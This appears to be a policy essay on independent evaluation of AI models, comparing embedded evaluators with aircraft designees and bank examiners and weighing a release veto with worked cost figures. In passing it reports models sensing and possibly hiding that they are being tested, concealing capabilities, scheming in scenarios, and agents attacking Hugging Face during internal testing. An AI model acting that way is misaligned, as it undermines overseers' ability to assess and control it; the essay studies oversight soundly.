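- *What the FAA knew.* A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's representatives.
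- *What changed late.* Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers had been unaware of this.
- *Who could object.* In September 2020, the House transportation committee published its final report, which cited a 2016 Boeing survey. Among the representatives who answered, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

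The same committee found that in 2012, years before certification, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the representatives had formal authority but little real authority. They could refuse to approve a design, but the people who wanted the approval controlled their careers. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve individual representatives, barred manufacturers from interfering with their work, and gave representatives a protected way to contact the FAA directly.

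This arrangement has no adoption rate, because the representatives approve work instead of recommending changes. It is also a poor match for METR's position at Anthropic, since METR employs its own staff and takes no fees from AI companies. It is more like a developer's internal safety team, or a paid contractor if a government ever let one certify models on its behalf. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed say their former colleagues have a similar fear.

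Aircraft certification also relied on detailed standards, which AI lacks. One FAA rule requires that any failure that could destroy an aircraft be extremely improbable. The standards did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes, because Boeing underestimated how severe an MCAS failure could be and the FAA didn't have the information to correct the error. An agreed standard for AI models would help evaluators only if they could also see how the developer had applied it.

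### Resident bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners. Amodei cited banking as a precedent in his September essay because supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”* (2026), a Chinese report of a CNBC story. Clubic reports that Anthropic has accepted that the parallel is imperfect.

Examiners at the largest American banks work on the premises, use internal systems and question employees, and METR's team can do much of this at Anthropic. But Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people can keep up with the documents a leading AI developer produces. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice.

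The larger difference is legal. Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in bank regulation and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that government examiners can make a bank stop an activity, limit its growth or replace its managers, and in extreme cases can close it. The examiners' agency issues these orders under federal laws against "unsafe or unsound" practices, and the bank can contest many of them. Examiners' findings usually don't lead to an order. An examiner who finds a weak control can have the agency send a notice called a "matter requiring attention", and the bank has a strong reason to act on it because it knows an order could follow.

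No such agency backs an embedded AI evaluator. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW has tested unreleased models for Anthropic and OpenAI, told CNBC that evaluators can make sure a developer decides with full knowledge of a risk, but the developer still makes the decision. Hill thinks evaluators look much like an internal compliance department if the company chooses them, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions.

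That comparison is a little unfair to METR, which can publish what it finds at Anthropic without the company's approval. Bank examiners generally can't publish their reports and ratings, which are confidential by law, so a bank's customers may learn of a serious weakness only after the bank has failed. But an examiner has a much better chance than METR of getting the weakness fixed.

Supervisors' legal powers help only if they use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not pushed hard enough to get them fixed. Hill also acknowledges that people have often accused examiners of being too close to the banks, and that constant supervision is expensive, which favours large firms over small rivals.

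American regulators are now making those powers harder to use. *Ready or not, bank examination is changing for good* (Campbell, 2026) describes a proposal to change examiners' ratings of banks as part of a wider shift in supervision. Under the Federal Reserve's new principles, staff can take enforcement action over unsafe practices only if they believe the practices create "an abnormal probability of abnormal harm" to a bank's finances. According to FedScoop's *Financial agency rule changes leave banks open to cyber threats*, Senator Elizabeth Warren objects that the probability of a cyberattack is hard to estimate, and cites the attack on Hugging Face.

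Such a test would suit AI even less. The chance that a model will cause a catastrophe is harder to estimate than the chance that a loan will go bad, and most of the damage would fall on people outside the company. If legislators want a regulator to back AI evaluators, as bank regulators back their examiners, they will have to write a standard based on harm to the public.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

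It's tempting to rank these arrangements by how often people follow the outsider's advice, but each figure counts something different.

| Arrangement | Figure and period | What one case is | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | 82%, 1967–2006 (AIN) | A recommendation, from a new chart to a national rule | The recipient carries it out, in the NTSB's judgement |
| Project Zero | 96.9%, February 2015 to July 2025 (Project Zero) | One software flaw | A fix within 90 days, or 104 with the extension |
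| FDA committees | 88%, votes of 2010–2021 (Daval and colleagues) | One vote on a regulatory question | The FDA's action matches the vote, even years later |
| Boeing's representatives | No comparable rate | A finding that part of a design complies | Not applicable |
| Bank examiners | No comparable rate | A notice or an order | The bank corrects the problem |

Project Zero's figure is the highest partly because Project Zero asks for the least. A patch may take a few engineers a few weeks, and hardly anyone at the company will defend the flaw. A new safety rule may cost an industry a great deal for years, and if the FDA refuses to approve a drug, the maker can lose the whole product. The FDA doesn't bear the drug company's losses or pay for its research, so it loses less money by following its advisers than a developer does by following advice to withhold its own model.

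The rates also depend on how each organisation counts. Project Zero's rate falls to 85% without the extension, and the FDA's falls to 67% for new drugs that the committees voted against. METR's tally of 8 out of 17 for gpt-oss is lower than any of these rates, but most of those recommendations were about how to run experiments, which is yet another kind of request.

An evaluator can even raise its adoption rate by asking for less. An evaluator that makes nine requests for clearer graphs and one for a month's delay has a rate of 90% if the developer grants everything except the delay. If it asks only for the delay and gets it, its rate is 100%, based on one request. For AI evaluators, recording how urgent each request is and how much it would burden the developer would be more useful than publishing one percentage.

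## Should an outside evaluator be able to stop a release?

An evaluator's most demanding request is that a developer not release a model. Under the embedded-evaluator agreements of 2026, the developer can apparently still refuse, but a veto would remove that option. No private evaluator seems to have a veto, so there is no record of how one works in practice, and people base their arguments on incentives and the quality of the tests.

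### The case for a veto

A developer collects the revenue from a release, but much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never bought it. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objects that the companies racing to ship products and satisfy investors also decide whether those products are safe. She accepts that some people regard Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as responsible, but thinks the public shouldn't have to rely on the discretion of a few executives.

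In the earlier hypothetical example, fixing the problem and delaying the release would cost the developer more than bad publicity would, even though the model could do $500 million of damage to outsiders. A developer that considers only its own money will still release the model, even with more evidence of the problem, unless someone makes the release more expensive for it or forbids it.

Some harm can't be undone. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that people control an irreversible decision only if they can prevent or limit it in advance. In their view, AI companies build the systems and make the decisions, while independent evaluators can examine the systems and give warnings but can't stop anything.

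One proposal would place a team of supervisors inside each developer, paid from a pooled fund. A contract would let the team stop the developer from starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. The person holding this power would not report to the chief executive. Three of the proposal's authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have a stake in the idea.

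Rosenbacke and colleagues also think a warning has little force if its recipient knows that no order will follow. An evaluator without a veto has the least influence when its advice is most expensive to follow, as the NTSB found when it spent two decades asking for cockpit video recorders. A veto might have most of its effect without being used if developers changed their plans to avoid it.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that if AI executives really believe their systems have a meaningful probability of causing human extinction, those systems should need a licence before deployment, as nuclear reactors and commercial aircraft do (TechDefused, *The White House just proved Anthropic's own argument*). His argument supports letting an outside body refuse a release, but governments normally grant licences. Giving that power to a nonprofit or a consultancy goes further,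 and many of the objections are to doing so.

### The case against

Some evaluators doubt that their tests provide strong enough evidence to justify stopping a release. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results vary more when evaluators test a system instead of a single model, and more still when they test several interacting agents. Outside testers also often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group.

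These weaknesses mostly make a pass less trustworthy than a fail. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a capability result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find ways to draw out more capability than the testers did. Apollo Research (2026) adds that models' awareness of being tested undermines the evidence, and expects more capable models to hide this awareness better. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all speculated during evaluations that they might be in a test.

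A model that writes a working cyberattack can do so, but one that fails may be hiding the ability, or the tester may have run out of time. The unreliability of tests is therefore a fairly weak argument against letting evaluators veto a release over a capability they have demonstrated. It is a much stronger argument against treating an evaluator's consent as proof that a model is safe. It also counts against vetoes over subtler faults, such as a tendency to scheme, because an artificial scenario may have provoked the alarming behaviour.

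Private evaluators don't answer to the public either. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites findings that auditing is concentrated in well-resourced places and that people from the Global South are underrepresented among evaluators. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) proposes veto bodies with fixed membership quotas to keep privileged people from dominating them and excluding the affected communities. Quotas could make such a body more representative, but its members would still need technical staff to tell them whether a filter works.

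Most warnings about abuse concern governments. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with another commentator that arbitrary, informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour insiders, and adds that they make planning impossible and invite corruption. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) describes how the US government classified encryption as a weapon and spent decades trying to keep strong versions from civilians, partly to preserve its ability to spy.

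A private body could misuse a veto in similar ways and with fewer checks on it. It could favour a developer that funds it, or use release decisions to impose its own view of how fast AI should advance. It could also become too weak to block any release. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a developer could have the contract written so that the conditions for a stop never arise, or could end the contract.

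Delaying a release can harm people other than the developer's shareholders. Mowshowitz describes the White House refusing to let Anthropic give important European firms access to a model, although those firms wanted to secure their own systems. A veto over one developer may also benefit a less careful rival. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want contract terms that halt training and release to take effect only after a set number of developers have signed.

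### What the evaluators and developers want

METR, Apollo, AVERI, OpenAI and Anthropic have published a great deal about outside evaluation and very little about a veto for evaluators.

METR's recent proposals concern access, interviews, investigations and publication. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy an early Claude Opus 4, but in its published proposals it asks for deeper and earlier access, not for the right to enforce such advice. Miles Brundage, who leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and colleagues recommend a design in which auditors check a company's claims, reach conclusions and make recommendations. A separate "auditor of auditors" could revoke an auditor's accreditation but would have no power over releases.

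Brundage and Charles Foster, a member of METR's policy staff, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter in a personal capacity. The letter doesn't include a request for a veto, but signing it isn't evidence of opposition to stronger powers, since Russell signed it too. The signatories set minimum conditions for embedded work, which they called a complement to other kinds of oversight.

OpenAI says outside assessments help "inform responsible deployment decisions", which leaves the decisions with OpenAI. Anthropic accepts in principle that the government should be able to stop a release under a statute. Anthropic and Russell therefore probably disagree mainly about when a government's permission should be required, not about whether a government should ever be able to refuse it.

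### How often would a veto be right?

To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose 5 out of 100 models are dangerous. The evaluator's test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones, and the evaluator vetoes every flagged model.

The evaluator stops 4 of the 5 dangerous models (80%) and 9.5 of the 95 safe ones (10%). About 30% of its vetoes (4 of 13.5) are therefore correct, and it wrongly stops about 2.4 safe models for every dangerous one it stops (9.5 ÷ 4).

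Most of the vetoes are wrong because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones, not because the test is especially bad. If 1 model in 100 were dangerous, about 7% of vetoes would be right, and if 20 in 100 were, about 67% would be.

A veto that is usually wrong can still be worth having if a dangerous release does far more harm than a needless delay. Suppose each day of delay costs $2 million, as in the earlier example, and the developer repairs every dangerous model that the veto stops. Over the 100 models, the veto then prevents four dangerous releases and causes 9.5 needless delays. The table gives the net result in millions of dollars, after subtracting any benefits of a dangerous release from its harm.

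| Harm from one dangerous release | 14-day stops | 90-day stops | 180-day stops | Longest stop that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | +134 | −1,310 | −3,020 | 21 days |
| $500 million | +1,734 | +290 | −1,420 | 105 days |
| $10 billion | +39,734 | +38,290 | +36,580 | Nearly 6 years |

If the worst release would cause $100 million in harm, the veto is worthwhile only if the evaluator can clear a safe model within three weeks. At $10 billion, it is worthwhile with almost any plausible delay. Two people who agree about the quality of the tests can therefore reach different conclusions about a veto because they disagree about how much harm the worst release could cause. No one has reliable figures for that harm or for the share of models that are dangerous.

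The table assumes that without a veto the developer would release all 100 models, which favours the veto. Developers do act on some warnings. If this developer heeded 3 of the 4 correct warnings and recognised every false alarm, a veto would prevent only one more dangerous release and still cause 9.5 wrongful stops. If each dangerous release caused $500 million of harm and each stop lasted 90 days, the veto's net effect would fall from a gain of $290 million to a loss of $1.21 billion. A veto adds the most when the developer can't tell correct warnings from false alarms, or can tell but has no reason to act on the correct ones.

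Having a second team repeat the test would reduce the total number of mistakes. If the veto applied only when both teams flagged a model, it would stop 3.2 dangerous models and about one safe one, so 77% of vetoes would be right. But 1.8 dangerous models would be released instead of 1. The calculation also assumes that the two teams' errors are independent, though a model that recognises one team's test may well recognise the other's.

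### Designs that stop short of a private veto

A *duty to respond* causes no wrongful stops, because the developer still decides. It adds a record of who decided and why. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to write that record before acting, and to include the name of the person responsible for the decision and any challenge to it. If the release proves harmful, that person is accountable for having overridden the warning, and the evaluator is accountable only for the quality of its finding.

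The executive would be judged on how the decision was made, not on how it turned out. A surgeon can keep the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients, and an executive judged only on disasters has a similar reason to refuse every useful but risky release. Signing a reason for the decision takes little effort, and developers could accept that duty now, but it can't stop an executive who has a poor reason and is willing to sign it.

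*Direct access to the board* moves accountability to the directors. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can delay releases, a power close to a veto. But according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, so the committee learns about the evidence from the managers it might have to overrule. An evaluator who could speak to the committee directly could correct an optimistic briefing. If the committee then approved the release anyway, the directors could not later claim they hadn't been warned.

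Directors still share the company's interest in the launch, so board access helps less when most of the harm would fall on outsiders. Brundage and colleagues would, in some cases, also send regulators the full, unredacted audit report.

A *temporary hold* makes the evaluator answerable for a delay and the developer answerable for any release after the hold expires. It can do better than a veto when the possible harm is moderate. In the $500 million row of the table, a 14-day hold would prevent two dangerous releases even if half the developers with a dangerous model released it unrepaired on day 15. The net gain would be $734 million, compared with $290 million for a veto with 90-day stops. At $10 billion the veto does better, because the two dangerous releases that the hold fails to prevent cost far more than any delay.

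Two weeks is too short for the filter in the earlier example, which takes four weeks to rebuild and retest. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let the supervisor impose a short emergency stop that only a separate independent body could extend, with a fast right of appeal. They would also publish every override, and record and review the supervisor's decisions *not* to act. Without the last rule, an evaluator that wanted to keep its place at the developer could hold the power for years and never use it.

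A wrongful 14-day hold would cost the developer $28 million at the rate used here, and a small nonprofit evaluator could not compensate it for the loss. But letting developers sue over honest mistakes would make evaluators afraid to use the hold. Without that threat, evaluators would have to be held accountable in some other way, such as having to publish their reasons and losing the power after several badly supported holds.

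*Release in stages* reduces the losses from a wrong decision, whether the mistake is releasing the model or holding it back. The developer gives the model to a few vetted customers, then widens access if the evaluator finds no serious problem in how they use it. If this limited release kept 40% of the model's value and avoided 90% of the harm, the longest worthwhile delay in the $500 million row would rise from 105 days to about 158. The limited release also produces evidence from real use, which the tests lack.

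The developer is accountable for each stage it approves on its own. If widening access requires the evaluator's consent, the two share responsibility, and their agreement should specify in advance what evidence would justify the next stage. Releasing in stages doesn't help with a model that anyone can download, because the first release gives everyone access. It also doesn't address risks from the developer's own use of the model.

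In the remaining design, *a regulator decides* based on the evaluator's report. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), regulators would use independent tests to decide whether to authorise potentially high-risk models. If the results were not good enough, they could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training instead of refusing outright. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, compares a power to pause deployments to bank stress tests. Under its proposal, the Federal Trade Commission or a new agency could enforce limits set in advance, while developers could go on training and testing their models freely. That freedom makes the proposal easier for developers to accept, but it means the limits would not cover internal training and testing, during which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

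Here the evaluator is accountable for its evidence, and the regulator is accountable for the decision, which it must defend to courts and legislators. The US government's suspension of two Claude models in June shows what can go wrong without a proper procedure. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the government plausibly had the legal authority, but that the facts were unclear. A proposal in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, would create a statutory review agency and put the burden of proof on the government. A restriction could last only if it had an independently validated finding and a written decision behind it, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines.

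Those limits address much of the worry about arbitrary power, but less of the worry about excessive caution. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, because they will face an inquiry if they approve a dangerous model but may never hear about the people a safe model would have helped if they block it. Deadlines also help with this, because they force the agency either to produce evidence or to allow the release. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) suggests that the most workable answer may be a new agency that combines company tests, outside audits and government authority. Such an agency would need far more money and technical staff than CAISI's successor has, and it might take years to build.

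Of these designs, a short hold that a public body can extend addresses most of the objections to a private veto. The evaluator can act quickly on a finding, but a body accountable to the public decides whether a long delay is worth its cost. If a release would be irreversible and could cause billions of dollars in harm, the figures above support requiring that body's approval beforehand.

### Does evaluation without authority give false assurance?

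Some critics think outside evaluation may do harm if the evaluator can't stop anything. Hatheway argues that reviewing a model is not meaningful oversight if the review has no consequences. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers answer questions about control in public, but predict that markets will take the answers as a sign that the problem is under control.

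When a developer announces that independent experts have examined its model, customers may assume that the experts approved it, even if they spent just four days testing for one kind of risk. If the model then causes harm, the developer can point to the outside review, and the evaluator can reply that it only gave advice. In 2024, METR had to correct this sort of misunderstanding about its role.

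Even without power over a release, an evaluator can inform people other than the developer. A customer can choose another model, an insurer can raise its price, and a legislator can write a rule. Boise State Public Radio reports that outside evaluators have already revealed more about companies' work and made the public more aware of the risks. OpenAI makes a similar claim for its new agreements in a post quoted by ITPro, saying that public reports can give people a clearer view of how developers manage risk. Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence about safety, though he thinks it is hard to say at any given time whether they are sufficient.

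This reply works only for findings that reach those people. It doesn't defend confidential advice that the developer advertises but doesn't publish, or a report whose evidence the developer has removed.

A veto would not remove false assurance and could make it worse. The public would read the evaluator's consent as a certificate of safety, even though one dangerous model in five passes the test in the example above. Responsibility could also become less clear, because two bodies would have approved the release and each could blame the other. Whatever powers evaluators have, a report would mislead fewer people if it stated what the evaluator did not examine and who decided to release the model. Brundage and colleagues also propose that findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, so that a developer could not cite an approval from March for a model it changed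 in June.
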